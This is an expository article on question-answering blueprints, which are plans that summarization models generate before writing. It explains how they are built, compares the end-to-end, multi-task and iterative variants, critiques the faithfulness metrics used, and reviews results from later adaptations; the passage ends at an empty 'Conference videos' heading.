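# Question-Answering Blueprints for Faithful and Attributable Text Generation

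## Why generated summaries were given a plan

A question-answering blueprint is an ordered list of questions and answers that a language model writes before, or while, it writes a summary or a long answer. The list sets what the text will cover and in what order. For example, a blueprint for a short encyclopedia entry on the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, has four questions with answers. One question is "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" Its answer, "Ford", also appears in the entry as part of a sentence about who built the car in those years. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* to make generated text more faithful to its source and easier to inspect.

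The paper has nine authors, with Shashi Narayan first and Mirella Lapata last. The version they posted in 2022 lists all nine under Google Research. The journal version, *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, appeared in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) in August 2023. It lists seven of them at Google DeepMind in the UK and the other two, Annie Louis and Anders Sandholm, at Google Research.

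### Fluent summaries with unsupported claims

By 2020 neural networks could summarize a news article in good English, but the summaries were often wrong. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected one-sentence summaries by four systems of 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset. Three trained annotators marked every span in the summaries that the article did not support. Depending on the system, all three agreed on at least one unsupported word in 73% to 79% of the summaries. For example, from an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative primary for the London mayoral race, one system generated the claim that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London".

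XSum is a hard case, so those percentages don't represent summaries in general. Its reference summaries, which models learn from, are introductory sentences written by the articles' journalists, and 77% of these also contained something absent from the rest of the article. A model trained on such pairs is likely to learn to add things too. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of what the models added from outside the article was wrong. Summaries that stay close to the source's wording do better. *FEQA* (2020) reports much higher faithfulness for near-extractive summaries, which mostly copy, than for the output of XSum-trained models, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites a study of three other systems in which a quarter of the summaries had invented content.

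Such errors were also hard to trace. The usual encoder-decoder architecture reads the source and then generates the summary one token at a time. It has no intermediate step that would show an engineer or reader whether a false name in the summary came from choosing the wrong content or from wording the right content badly.

### Faithfulness, grounding, informativeness and attribution

An invented example helps to distinguish four qualities. Suppose a council notice says that the town library reopened on 4 May after two years of repairs costing £3 million, and that it now has a children's room. A person writes the reference summary: "The library reopened on 4 May after repairs costing £3 million, and it now has a children's room." A model first generates a blueprint of two question-answer pairs, "When did the library reopen? 4 May" and "What did the repairs cost? £5 million". It then generates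 this summary: "The library reopened on 4 May after repairs costing £5 million."

Grounding is the degree to which a text follows its own blueprint, and the model's sentence follows its blueprint completely. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the text, and the sentence is unfaithful because it gives the wrong cost. Informativeness is the share of the reference summary's content that the text conveys. The sentence gets the date right but the cost wrong, and it leaves out the children's room. Attribution means linking a statement to the passage that supports it, for instance by citing the notice. The sentence has no citation. The original blueprint models didn't produce citations either; *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) added them.

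A text can follow its plan exactly and still be false. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from FROST, an earlier system whose plans are lists of names, dates and numbers. For an article about a football transfer, FROST generated the plan "Walsall", "Falkirk", "Liam Leahy" and "two", then a summary saying that Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. The player was Luke Leahy. Neither "Liam" nor "two" appeared in the article, but according to the reference summary the contract did run for two years, so one of the two unsupported details was true. Faithfulness means support in the source rather than truth, so a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake.

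The blueprint paper presents the summary's dependence on the plan as an advantage, because if the plan is wrong, the summary will be wrong too, and the plan will explain the error. This seems right for diagnosing errors, but it requires a person or program to compare the plan with the source.

### The measures

ROUGE, the standard score for summaries, measures overlap in wording with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The result is usually an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the generated text matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference appears in the generated text). The blueprint experiments use RougeLSum, a form of ROUGE-L that treats line breaks as sentence boundaries.

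Word overlap with the reference is a poor guide to faithfulness. Ten of the eleven words in the false library sentence occur in the reference, in the same order. The sentence about Nigel Goldsmith scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, well above its system's average of 30.0. Across the study, Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.197 between ROUGE-1 and human judgments of faithfulness, where 1 means perfect agreement.

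Question-answering F1 measures informativeness more directly. Narayan and colleagues turn the reference summary into question-answer pairs, have a separate question-answering model look for the answers in the generated text, and compare its answers with the reference answers word by word. In the library case, the reference yields three questions. The model finds "4 May", which matches fully and scores 1. It finds "£5 million" where the reference has "£3 million", so one word of two matches and the F1 is 0.5. It finds no answer about the children's room, which scores 0. The average is 0.5, which includes partial credit for a wrong figure. If the researchers instead ask the questions from the summarization model's own blueprint about the same sentence, both answers match and the grounding score is 1.

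For faithfulness they use an entailment score, the share of a text's sentences that a trained classifier judges to follow from the source:

F(s) = (1/n) Σ E(D, sᵢ)

Here s is the generated text, n is the number of sentences in it, sᵢ is the i-th sentence and D is the source. E is the classifier's output for whether D entails sᵢ, converted from a probability to 1 or 0. If the source is too long for the classifier to process at once, the researchers split it, compute a probability for each part and keep the highest. They then set E to 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The following example uses invented numbers for a four-sentence summary of a source in two parts.

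| Sentence | Part 1 | Part 2 | Highest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0 |

Three of the four sentences pass, so F(s) = 3/4, or 75 on the paper's 100-point scale. The plain average of the highest probabilities would have been about 61. The cut-off treats a near-certain sentence and a doubtful one alike. Splitting the source can also make a supported sentence fail. If the fourth sentence joins a fact from the first part to a fact from the second, it may well fail because neither part supports it alone, even though the whole source does.

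There is reasonable evidence that the score tracks what people mean by faithfulness. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, the classifier's output correlated with those ratings at 0.774. An older and weaker classifier reached 0.431 in the XSum study, more than twice the correlation for ROUGE-1. But the score is computed without the reference summary, which makes it easy to game. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that any document entails its own first sentence, so a system that copied that sentence would get full marks. The score therefore needs to be reported with ROUGE or question-answering F1. In the FROST experiments, however, Narayan and colleagues concluded that entailment was not a reliable indicator of faithfulness for articles that contained every name and number in their reference summaries.

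### The three datasets

AQuaMuSe pairs each question, taken from Google's Natural Questions, with an average of six or seven web documents and a long answer from Wikipedia. The answers are mostly copied, with 98% of their words occurring in the source. The task in WikiCatSum is to write the lead section of a Wikipedia article on a film, company or animal from a large set of web pages. SummScreen-FD contains television transcripts of about 8,000 words each, from 88 shows, with recaps of about 127 words written by members of the public. Two thirds of the adjacent word pairs in these recaps never occur in the transcript.

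The datasets differ in difficulty and in how reliable the entailment score is. In SummScreen-FD, the plot emerges indirectly, through conversations far apart in the transcript. A sentence of a good recap may draw on several of them, so splitting the input probably does more harm on this dataset than on the other two.

### Plans before blueprints

Planning is older than neural text generation. In 1993 Karen Spärck Jones described summarization as three steps: build a representation of the source, derive from it a representation of the summary, and write the text. Researchers never agreed on what form the summary's representation should take. They tried discourse trees, sequences of propositions, fixed schemas and patterns in how a text moves from one entity to the next. Encoder-decoder models mostly skipped the middle step and learned to go directly from source to summary.

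FROST restored a simple form of planning. During training, a program extracts the names, dates and numbers from each reference summary and places them, in order, before the summary. For a two-sentence summary of the film *Frozen*, this entity chain is "Frozen, Disney; Princess Anna, Kristoff, Snow Queen Elsa". The model learns to produce the chain and the summary as one sequence. Given a new document d, it first generates a chain c with probability p(c|d), and then a summary s conditioned on both the chain and the document, with probability p(s|c,d).

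Planning made the model better at choosing entities. On CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories, F1 between the entities in generated and reference summaries rose from 49.9 to 53.2. But planning did not consistently make its summaries more faithful. On XSum articles whose reference summaries contain entities absent from the article, annotators rated faithfulness at 3.15 out of 5 for ordinary summaries, 3.11 for planned ones, and 3.31 for planned ones when the model was also pretrained to plan. Narayan and colleagues write that the planning objective "does not ensure faithfulness", because a model trained on noisy summaries also learns noisy plans.

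Editing the plans did help. The researchers took the best planner's chains, deleted every entity that was not in the article, and had the model write again from what remained. The share of entities in the summaries that also appeared in the article rose from 36% to 75%, and the faithfulness rating rose from 3.31 to 3.53. With training data cleaned on the same principle, the rating reached 3.85. These ratings come from only 50 articles, so the smaller differences mean little, and the editing alone lowered ROUGE-1 by about four points. Still, it seems fairly clear that the plan was useful mainly because a program could check it against the source and correct it before the model wrote the summary.

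The Leahy example also shows how little an entity chain controls. After the program had removed "Liam" and "two", the model wrote that Walsall had signed Leahy "on a free transfer", a detail that was not in the chain. A question with its answer also specifies what happened to the people named, which a list of names leaves open.

### Questions under Discussion

The questions came from linguistic theories of "Questions under Discussion", which hold that each assertion in a text answers a question, usually an implicit one. Van Kuppevelt's *Discourse structure, topicality and questioning* (1995) equated the topic of a stretch of text with the explicit or implicit question it answers. Roberts (1996, reissued in a journal in 2012) proposed that an utterance is relevant if and only if it addresses the question under discussion.

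In a newspaper example from *Discourse Analysis via Questions and Answers* (Ko, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early sentence reports that a route out of Sarajevo was due to open that day, and a later one reports that a cease-fire had made the opening possible. The later sentence answers the question "Why can they open a route?", which the earlier one raises. Rival theories, such as Rhetorical Structure Theory, label the link between two sentences with a relation from a fixed list. For a pair of sentences about the crippled Kepler space telescope, the label is "Elaboration-Additional" and the question is "What plans does NASA have for the damaged spacecraft?" The question would be more useful to a writer as an instruction.

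Narayan and colleagues draw on this theory but state that they do not directly implement any version of it. Blueprints differ considerably from the theory, in which a question has to arise from what the text has already established, and large questions can contain smaller ones. A blueprint is a flat list, and for the training examples a program derives its questions from the finished summary. Thus the Shelby Mustang blueprint includes "In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced?", although nothing earlier in the entry mentions a fifth generation. Ko and colleagues regard questions that mention details too early as violations of the theory, and they hid names from their question generator to get fewer of them. Such questions do no harm in a plan, since a plan is meant to include content that the text does not yet contain.

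Lapata still introduced blueprints through linguistic theory when she presented the work on 24 March 2024 at Text2Story, a workshop on narrative in Glasgow. Text2Story (2024) lists her keynote as "Visual Storytelling with Question-Answer Plans", which is also the title of a 2023 paper that applies blueprints to stories about image sequences. Her slides, Lapata (2024), instead use the title of the TACL paper, *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*. They go from the black-box nature of text generation to Questions under Discussion, then to blueprints, and then to the images.

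Four days earlier she had given a broader keynote, "Prompting is not all you need!", at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference. In her abstract, on EACL's *Invited Speakers* page (2024), she argues that specialist models still have a place beside large general ones because they can be more efficient, inclusive and explainable. Her two examples are opinion summarization and crosslingual semantic parsing (turning sentences in several languages into formal representations), so the abstract shows her general view of structure and does not specifically defend blueprints.

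## How question-answer plans are built, used and edited

Summarization datasets contain sources and reference summaries but no blueprints, so Narayan and colleagues had to create blueprints before training a model to produce them. A program derives a blueprint b from each reference summary s, and nobody writes or checks the questions by hand. This turns each training pair (d, s), where d is the source, into a triple (d, b, s).

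### From a summary to a blueprint

The two-sentence Shelby Mustang entry describes the car as a variant of the Ford Mustang that Shelby American built from 1965 to 1968 and Ford built from 1969 to 1970. It adds that Ford revived the name for a new model after the fifth-generation Mustang appeared in 2005. SpaCy, an open-source language-processing library, finds the noun phrases and names in this text, and each one becomes a candidate answer. T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, then generates a question for each answer. Narayan and colleagues had trained it to do this on SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions and answers, by giving it a passage and an answer and having it produce the question.

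This gives 18 pairs, many of them near-duplicates. For example, the question in three pairs is what the car is a variant of, and the answers are "the Ford Mustang", "Ford Mustang" and "Mustang". Three filters then shorten the list.

The round-trip check answers each question again and drops the pair if the new answer differs from the one used to generate the question. For example, T5 generated "What was the final year that Shelby American built the Mustang?" from the answer "1970", but the correct answer is 1968. The check removes this pair and one other, leaving 16.

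The Rheme filter splits the summary into propositions, short stretches of text that each make one claim. It cuts at punctuation, relative pronouns, prepositions and words such as "and" or "but". Within each proposition, it keeps the question whose answer comes last, or the one with the longest answer if several tie. The filter is named after the linguistic term for the new information in a sentence, as opposed to the theme, which the reader already knows. New information usually comes late in a sentence, so the rule favours questions that ask for it. Six pairs remain, one for each proposition.

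The Coverage filter removes overlap between question-answer pairs. It starts with all the words of the summary, picks the pair that shares the most words with them, removes the shared words from the list, and repeats with the remaining words until no pair matches. This leaves four pairs, which the program sorts by where their answers occur in the summary.

| Proposition | Question kept by Rheme | Answer | After Coverage |
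|---|---|---|---|
| The Shelby Mustang is a high performance variant of the Ford Mustang | The Shelby Mustang is a high performance variant of what? | the Ford Mustang | dropped |
| was built by Shelby American | Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1965 to 1968? | Shelby American | dropped |
| from 1965 to 1968 | During what years was the Shelby Mustang built by Shelby American? | 1965 to 1968 | kept |
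| from 1969 to 1970 by Ford | Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970? | Ford | kept |
| Following the introduction of the fifth generation Ford Mustang in 2005 | In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced? | 2005 | kept |
| the Shelby nameplate was revived as a new high-performance model … | What was the Shelby Mustang revived as? | a new high-performance model | kept |

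Dropping the question about Shelby American does no harm, because the pair about the years contains the same fact. But without the top pair, the blueprint no longer includes the fact that the car is a variant of the Ford Mustang. By the rule as described, that pair should have stayed, because the word "variant" appears in none of the four remaining pairs. The program presumably does something slightly different. The blueprint also omits that Ford designed and built the revived model, because none of the 18 questions covered it.

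All of these steps use only the reference summary, not the source. The round-trip check can therefore catch questions that misrepresent the summary, but not information in the summary that is missing from the source. If a television fan writing a summary added a fact from memory, that fact enters the blueprint too. The risk is lowest for AQuaMuSe, whose answers are mostly copied. In WikiCatSum, 13% of the words in the reference summaries are absent from the source, compared with 17% in SummScreen-FD, although a new word doesn't necessarily mean a new fact.

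A later adaptation added a check against the source at this stage. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, trained models to describe statistical tables in English and several other languages, most of them African. The program generates five candidate question-answer pairs for each proposition in the reference sentence and drops any pair containing a number that is not in the table. In English, blueprints raised a learned score for how well the table supports the text from 0.513 to 0.523. In the multilingual setting they lowered it, from 0.552 to 0.542 for the small model with machine-translated blueprints, which Haussmann attributes partly to translation errors in the training plans. *Writing Like the Best* (2025) avoids annotated plans by prompting a large language model to turn an existing text into an outline of questions.

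In the finished blueprint, each answer comes before its question. This order gave better results in Narayan and colleagues' experiments than the reverse, which they consider more natural. Perhaps the model does better when it determines what the text will mention before phrasing a question about it.

The filters also keep the plan short. An average AQuaMuSe blueprint has about eight question-answer pairs and 159 words, while the average summary has 114 words. In the Shelby example, the two filters cut the number of pairs by a factor of four. If that is typical, an unfiltered blueprint would add more than 600 words before the summary, most of them repetitive.

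### Three ways to write from a plan

In a pipeline design, one model generates a blueprint from the source, with probability p(b|d), and another generates the summary from the blueprint alone, with probability p(s|b). Narayan and colleagues rejected this design because it needs an accurate and complete blueprint and carries any planning error into the summary.

In the Shelby example, even a correct training blueprint omits details that the reference summary includes. A model given only the blueprint's four question-answer pairs would have to produce the words "high performance variant of the Ford Mustang" with nothing to base them on, so training would reward it for guessing. All three blueprint models therefore keep the source available while generating the summary.

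**The end-to-end model** generates the blueprint and the summary as one sequence:

p(b; s | d) = p(b | d) · p(s | b, d)

Unlike the pipeline, this model includes the source document d in the last term, so it can still use information that the blueprint leaves out. The whole plan is complete before the summary begins, so it can set the order of the entire text.

Including the blueprint makes the output much longer. The average target grows from 114 words to 273 on AQuaMuSe, from 116 to 291 on WikiCatSum, and from 127 to 598 on SummScreen-FD, where a blueprint has 28 question-answer pairs on average. Encoder-decoder models tend to perform worse as their outputs get longer.

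Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, ran into this problem when they rebuilt the method on Phi-3.5-mini, a newer model with 3.8 billion parameters. Their end-to-end model sometimes generated such a long plan that its output limit left little room for the summary. In other cases the summary was almost a copy of the question-answer pairs. On five short stories, the end-to-end model's summaries covered 37% of the main events, compared with 56% for a version that learned planning as a separate task and generated summaries without first writing a plan. Two of the researchers judged the coverage themselves.

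**The multi-task model** shortens the output by leaving out the questions. Narayan and colleagues train a single model on two tasks in equal proportion. In both, the model first generates the list of answers, a. It then generates the summary, p(s|a, d), in one task and the questions for those answers, p(q|a, d), in the other. To summarize a new document, the model generates answers and a summary. The program then feeds the same answers back to the model, which generates questions for them.

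The summary therefore depends on the answers but not on the questions, which are generated after it. This brings back the weakness of FROST's entity chains, although a blueprint's answers also include ordinary noun phrases such as "a new high-performance model". A plan of "1965 to 1968" and "Ford" leaves unclear whether Ford built the car in those years or stopped building it. A user who reads the full blueprint may also think the questions helped plan the summary, when they only describe it afterwards.

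**The iterative model** has no overall plan. It generates a few question-answer pairs, then the sentence that goes with them, then the pairs for the next sentence, and so on. If the summary so far consists of sentences s₁ to sᵢ, the next step is:

p(bᵢ₊₁; sᵢ₊₁ | d, s₁, …, sᵢ)

Each step is short. On SummScreen-FD, a recap has about five sentences, so in each step the model writes roughly five question-answer pairs, or 90 words of plan, followed by a 24-word sentence. The model can also adjust its plan to what it has already written, which it cannot do when the plan is fixed at the start.

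As the formula shows, the model receives the earlier sentences but not the earlier plans. If a sentence failed to use one of its question-answer pairs, the model has no later record that the content is missing. It also cannot plan at the start to leave a point for the end. Grenander and colleagues tried a similar sentence-by-sentence scheme with plans made of story events instead of questions. It scored poorly, and they dropped it without publishing figures.

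### Changing the plan

Plans can be edited because these models generate text from left to right. Normally the model generates the plan and then the summary. To edit the plan, a person or program changes it, supplies the new version as though the model had generated it, and lets the model continue from there. This requires no retraining. An editor can delete a pair, change a question or an answer, or add a pair.

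In the library example, an editor who noticed the wrong cost could change "£5 million" to "£3 million" in the plan, and a well-grounded model would then generate a correct sentence. Deleting the question-answer pair is less reliable, because the model still has the source and may mention the cost anyway. With the iterative model, editing the plan for the third sentence doesn't change the first two sentences but can change everything after them.

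All this assumes that the model follows its plan, but some models follow theirs loosely. In one of Haussmann's examples, the blueprint contained the right percentage and year, but the description gave only the year.

Narayan and colleagues also automated one kind of edit. A program deletes the pairs in each generated blueprint whose answers do not occur in the source, and the model then writes from the remaining pairs. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same nine researchers, reports that this made the summaries more faithful, as a similar edit had done with FROST's plans.

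Another automatic edit keeps only one question for each sentence to make the summary more concise, again without training a new model. On SummScreen-FD, this would reduce the plan for a sentence from about five question-answer pairs to one, so the sentence has much less to convey.

### Text-Blueprint

Huot and colleagues put the models into a web application, also called Text-Blueprint, in which people could edit the plans. A user types a question such as "What is the Titanic known for?", and the system retrieves web pages and shows them beside a blueprint and a summary. The models are versions of LongT5, a 3-billion-parameter model for long inputs, trained on AQuaMuSe. They accept up to 4,096 tokens and generate up to 512.

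With the end-to-end model, the user clicks on question-answer pairs to remove or restore them, and the system regenerates the summary. Huot and colleagues show this with the query "Why is the sky blue?", for which the model generated eight pairs. In the first pair, the question is what scatters light less than air molecules do, and the answer is "the Sun". The pair reads fluently but makes no sense. A filter that looks for answers in the source would probably keep it because "the Sun" occurs in the retrieved pages, but a user who knows a little physics can remove it.

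The choice of pairs also controls the summary's length. With one selection, the summary explains in two sentences that blue light has shorter wavelengths and scatters more than red light. With a larger selection, it also explains why the sky turns red at sunset.

Users who want to add their own question to a question-answer plan must also supply the answer, which they usually don't know. Huot and colleagues therefore trained a third, interactive model on the same blueprints with the answers removed. The user types questions, and the model looks for the answers while it generates the summary. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* also uses plans made of questions alone.

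The appendix to *Text-Blueprint* has five examples of such edits, which show how much control they give the user. In a summary about the Statue of Liberty, the user replaced a question about Gustave Eiffel with "How was the Statue of Liberty transported to New York City?" The sentence about Eiffel disappeared, and the new summary mentioned that the statue was "later transported to New York City where it was reconstructed", but did not say how it was transported. For a query about the television series *Game of Thrones*, a user added "Has the actress received any awards?" The model wrote a sentence about "widespread critical acclaim" but named no award. When another user added "Can Native Americans ask for an eagle permit?", the summary gained the sentence "Native Americans may ask for an eagle permit", which mostly restates the question.

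The questions steer the topic, but they don't ensure that the text answers them. They also give a reader less to check than a plan with answers would. According to the original summary about the Statue of Liberty, the French marshal Nicolas Luckner presented the statue to the American ambassador in 1881. This is false, because Luckner was guillotined in 1794. The plan has questions about who received the statue and in what city, but not about who presented it, so Luckner's name doesn't appear there. His name is also gone from the edited summary, although the user changed only the question about Eiffel. A plan with answers might have included the false name, where the user could see it.

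Huot and colleagues expect manual editing to achieve more than automatic filtering, since people can also remove irrelevant questions and wrong answers. They cite other researchers' studies in which users of summarization tools preferred having control over the output and trusted it more on unfamiliar topics. But they did not measure how human edits affect blueprints and summaries, and left this to future work.

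The nearest substitute is an experiment by Grenander and colleagues, who replaced their model's plans with better ones from a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plans were lists of story events rather than questions. Coverage of the main events rose from 43% to 74%, and the share of claims that the story supported rose from 74% to 85%. These figures again come from only five stories, and they overstate the gains a user would see, because Claude produced its plans from the reference summaries, which no user would have. About one claim in seven was still unsupported, and the researchers observed that the model tended to follow the plan and then start inventing material.

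## Whether planning makes the text more faithful

Narayan and colleagues trained LongT5 on each of the three datasets without a plan, then trained the three blueprint models from the same base model. The table gives the entailment scores out of 100.

| Model | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen-FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongT5, no plan | 82.52 | 56.11 | 8.40 |
| End-to-end | 83.64 | 60.56 | 8.53 |
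| Multi-task | 83.37 | 52.09 | 9.57 |
| Iterative | 84.77 | 64.37 | 20.84 |

The iterative model scored highest on every dataset, but its lead varied a lot. On AQuaMuSe, where the answers are mostly copied and LongT5 already did well, it produced about one more supported sentence in every 44. On WikiCatSum, the gain was about one in 12. On SummScreen-FD, the score more than doubled, but roughly four in five sentences still counted as unsupported.

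In the other two models, planning did not always make the text more faithful. The multi-task model fell four points below LongT5 on WikiCatSum, and the end-to-end model gained almost nothing on SummScreen-FD. The end-to-end result may be due more to length than to planning. All the LongT5 models could generate at most 512 tokens, and the plan and recap in a typical training example came to 598 words, too long to fit.

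How much of the source a model reads also matters. Narayan and colleagues trained an ordinary T5 model that reads only 1,024 tokens, a quarter of LongT5's limit. LongT5 beat it by 12.5 points on AQuaMuSe, 9.9 on WikiCatSum and 7.6 on SummScreen-FD. The two models differ in other ways too, but on AQuaMuSe, switching from T5 to LongT5 raised the score over five times as much as adding the iterative plan did. Even LongT5 reads less than half of an average television transcript, and planning can't recover the plot from the part it doesn't read.

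An episode of the crime series *CSI* shows the kinds of errors behind the scores. Investigators look into the deaths of a man found in a dumpster and a married couple. In LongT5's recap, the couple were selling off rare records and the wife's ex-boyfriend was under suspicion, but in the episode the husband was hiding the records and the wife had no ex-boyfriend. The multi-task model named the killer as "Jackpot's pretzels", which is a restaurant. The iterative model's recap had more detail than the reference. Narayan and colleagues judged the additions correct, but one is questionable. The recap describes Missy Halter as "a woman who helped them find the records", while by the researchers' account she helped the husband hide them. Both could be true, but a reader of the recap would misunderstand her role.

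### Informativeness and entity chains

LongT5, which writes without a plan, had a higher question-answering F1 score than the best blueprint model on each dataset. The scores were 39.22 and 37.87 on AQuaMuSe, 22.97 and 20.55 on WikiCatSum, and 7.59 and 7.55 on SummScreen-FD. These results contradict Narayan and colleagues' conclusion that blueprint models are "inherently more informative" than models without a plan. If anything, this measure should favour the blueprint models, because its questions come from the reference blueprints those models learned to produce.

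ROUGE scores give the claim a little support. The multi-task model beat LongT5 by 1.3 points on WikiCatSum and 0.7 on SummScreen-FD, though it trailed by 2.2 on AQuaMuSe. But the multi-task model also became less faithful on WikiCatSum. The iterative model, which has the best entailment scores, lost 3.2 points of question-answering F1 on AQuaMuSe and 4.2 on WikiCatSum. On those two datasets, it seems to have given up some of the reference's content for better support in the source. On SummScreen-FD, where its faithfulness improved most, it lost only 0.04 points, but the score was below 8 and could not have fallen much.

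The paper's introduction also describes blueprints as a better form of plan than FROST's entity chains, but no results table in the posted paper includes an entity-chain system. The closest system is the multi-task model, which Narayan and colleagues describe as an extension of FROST with answers in place of entities. It scored 52, 62 and 21 for grounding on the three datasets, while the iterative model scored 69, 80 and 71. The gap is partly due to the design, since the grounding test uses the plan's questions and the multi-task model generates its questions separately from the summary.

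A smaller experiment on AQuaMuSe gives better evidence that the questions help. The multi-task model scored 51.4 ROUGE on the validation set, but only 49.8 when trained to generate answers and summaries without questions. Learning to generate questions appears to help even when the summary does not depend on them. But the experiment measured ROUGE, not faithfulness, and did not compare answers with entity names. It is plausible that blueprints work better than entity chains, but the published comparisons do not establish it.

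### What the raters judged

Narayan and colleagues also ran human studies, with 100 items per dataset and three raters per item. In the study of overall quality, raters scored LongT5 highest on AQuaMuSe and the iterative model highest on SummScreen-FD, by a narrow margin. In a second study, raters assessed redundancy in the plans, and in a third, they judged whether the content of each question-answer pair appeared in the summary. On SummScreen-FD, 12% of the iterative model's pairs were missing from its summaries, compared with 63% for the multi-task model. The automatic grounding scores ranked the two models the same way, so it is fairly safe to say that the iterative model follows its plans and the multi-task model often does not.

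Raters did not judge faithfulness to the source in any of the studies. The reason the paper gives for SummScreen-FD is that people cannot realistically read a whole transcript to assess a few sentences. The sources in AQuaMuSe are even longer, at about 13,000 words per question. The claim that blueprints make text more faithful therefore depends on the classifier.

The classifier matched human ratings well on SummEval, but SummEval consists of summaries of news articles, which are much shorter than these sources and written in a different style. That result is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate on television dialogue, which the researchers had to split into parts. The largest gain is therefore on the dataset where the measure is least certain. An inaccurate classifier would not necessarily favour one model over another, but it could favour the iterative model if generating one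 sentence at a time leads to simpler sentences that a single part of the transcript can support.

Text that is well grounded in its plan can still be wrong. In one published output about the novel *Cutting for Stone*, a blueprint model's plan includes the false claim that the book won a Man Booker Prize, and the text repeats it. Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* won the prize in 2009, the year Abraham Verghese's novel came out. A rater comparing the text with the plan would not catch the error. Errors in the plan account for some of the unsupported text. When a program deleted unsupported question-answer pairs from the plan, the iterative model's entailment score on SummScreen-FD rose from 20.84 to 24.12, but most of its sentences still failed the entailment check.

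### Tables in eight languages

Haussmann's experiment used a different kind of source, statistical tables. Its learned score, STATA, correlates at 0.59 with people's judgments of whether a table supports a description, much better than word overlap does.

The English gain of 0.01 came from training mT5-Small, a multilingual model, on only 902 examples. Haussmann considers the gain significant because STATA scores fall in a narrow range, from about 0.49 to 0.72. But the gain is only about 4% of that range, and the paper reports no significance test. FactKB, a second measure of factual support, also rose, from 0.24 to 0.28, but its correlation with human judgments on this task is only 0.22.

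When Haussmann trained on all eight languages, blueprints lowered the scores of both mT5-Small and the larger mT5-Large, which has 1.2 billion parameters. With translated plans, mT5-Large's average fell from 0.552 to 0.544. Plans left in English scored even lower, at 0.525 for mT5-Small and 0.519 for mT5-Large, and sometimes led the model to switch languages mid-sentence.

The results for individual languages partly support Haussmann's view that translation errors were to blame. With mT5-Large, blueprints raised the score in English, French, Swahili and Portuguese and lowered it in Arabic, Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá. English needed no translation, and French, Swahili and Portuguese were the three languages that Google Translate handled best in Haussmann's check. The differences are small and Haussmann calls them noisy, so the pattern may be due to chance. Translation errors also cannot explain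 why mT5-Small did worse with blueprints in all eight languages, including English, where its score fell from 0.551 to 0.529.

The other explanation is that the models often didn't follow their plans, so the plans could do little to make the descriptions more faithful. Haussmann measured the overlap in character sequences between each plan and its description. It was 0.61 in the English training data but only 0.39 in the English model's output. For the multilingual model, the figures were 0.43 and 0.36.

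*μPLAN* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) avoids the translation problem by planning with entities whose names in each language come from a knowledge base. It reports that summaries in English, Czech, French and German were more faithful with plans than without them.

### Lay summaries of scientific papers

Two studies from 2025, both co-written by Lapata, tested planning on newer models and asked people directly about faithfulness. In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted plans that would prompt the model to write the explanations general readers need in summaries of scientific papers.

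To build the plans, a parser based on Rhetorical Structure Theory first found the passages in each reference summary that explain or elaborate on something else. GPT-4o then wrote a question for each passage to answer. The plans contain only the questions. In the best version, one copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, learned to generate the questions from the paper, and another learned to write the summary from the paper and the questions.

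The study also rebuilt the multi-task blueprint model on Mistral-7B, using question-answer pairs generated by GPT-4o for training. It is one of the few direct tests of blueprints on a newer base model. The table gives scores for three datasets on SummaC, an automatic measure of whether the source entails the summary's sentences.

| Text | SciNews | eLife | PLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no plan | 64.10 | 58.31 | 60.02 |
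| Question-answer blueprint | 72.35 | 60.31 | 62.22 |
| Explanation questions | 72.40 | 61.35 | 62.27 |
| Human-written reference | 45.08 | 49.38 | 53.43 |

Blueprints raised the score by eight points on SciNews and by two on each of the others, so the benefit persisted on a larger model. Switching to explanation questions made little further difference, and the change was statistically significant only on eLife. Those questions helped more on VeriScore, which checks a summary's claims against outside knowledge. Mistral-7B scored 0.56 to 0.58 without a plan, 0.62 to 0.63 with blueprints and 0.71 to 0.75 with explanation questions. But VeriScore measures truth rather than faithfulness, so a true explanation from outside the paper can raise it.

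Automatic measures of faithfulness can be misleading. Human-written summaries scored lowest on them (bottom row of the table) because they add background and analogies that are not in the paper. But when three raters scored each summary of 15 papers for faithfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the human summaries highest. They also rated both planned models above the one without a plan, with explanation questions ahead of blueprints.

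This evidence, of a kind the 2023 study lacked, favours planning. But 15 papers is a small sample, and the raters were students of computer science or computational linguistics rather than specialists in the papers' subjects. Liu and colleagues also found errors in the planned summaries, such as one that wrongly linked the protein Musashi-1 to kidney cancer.

### Conference videos

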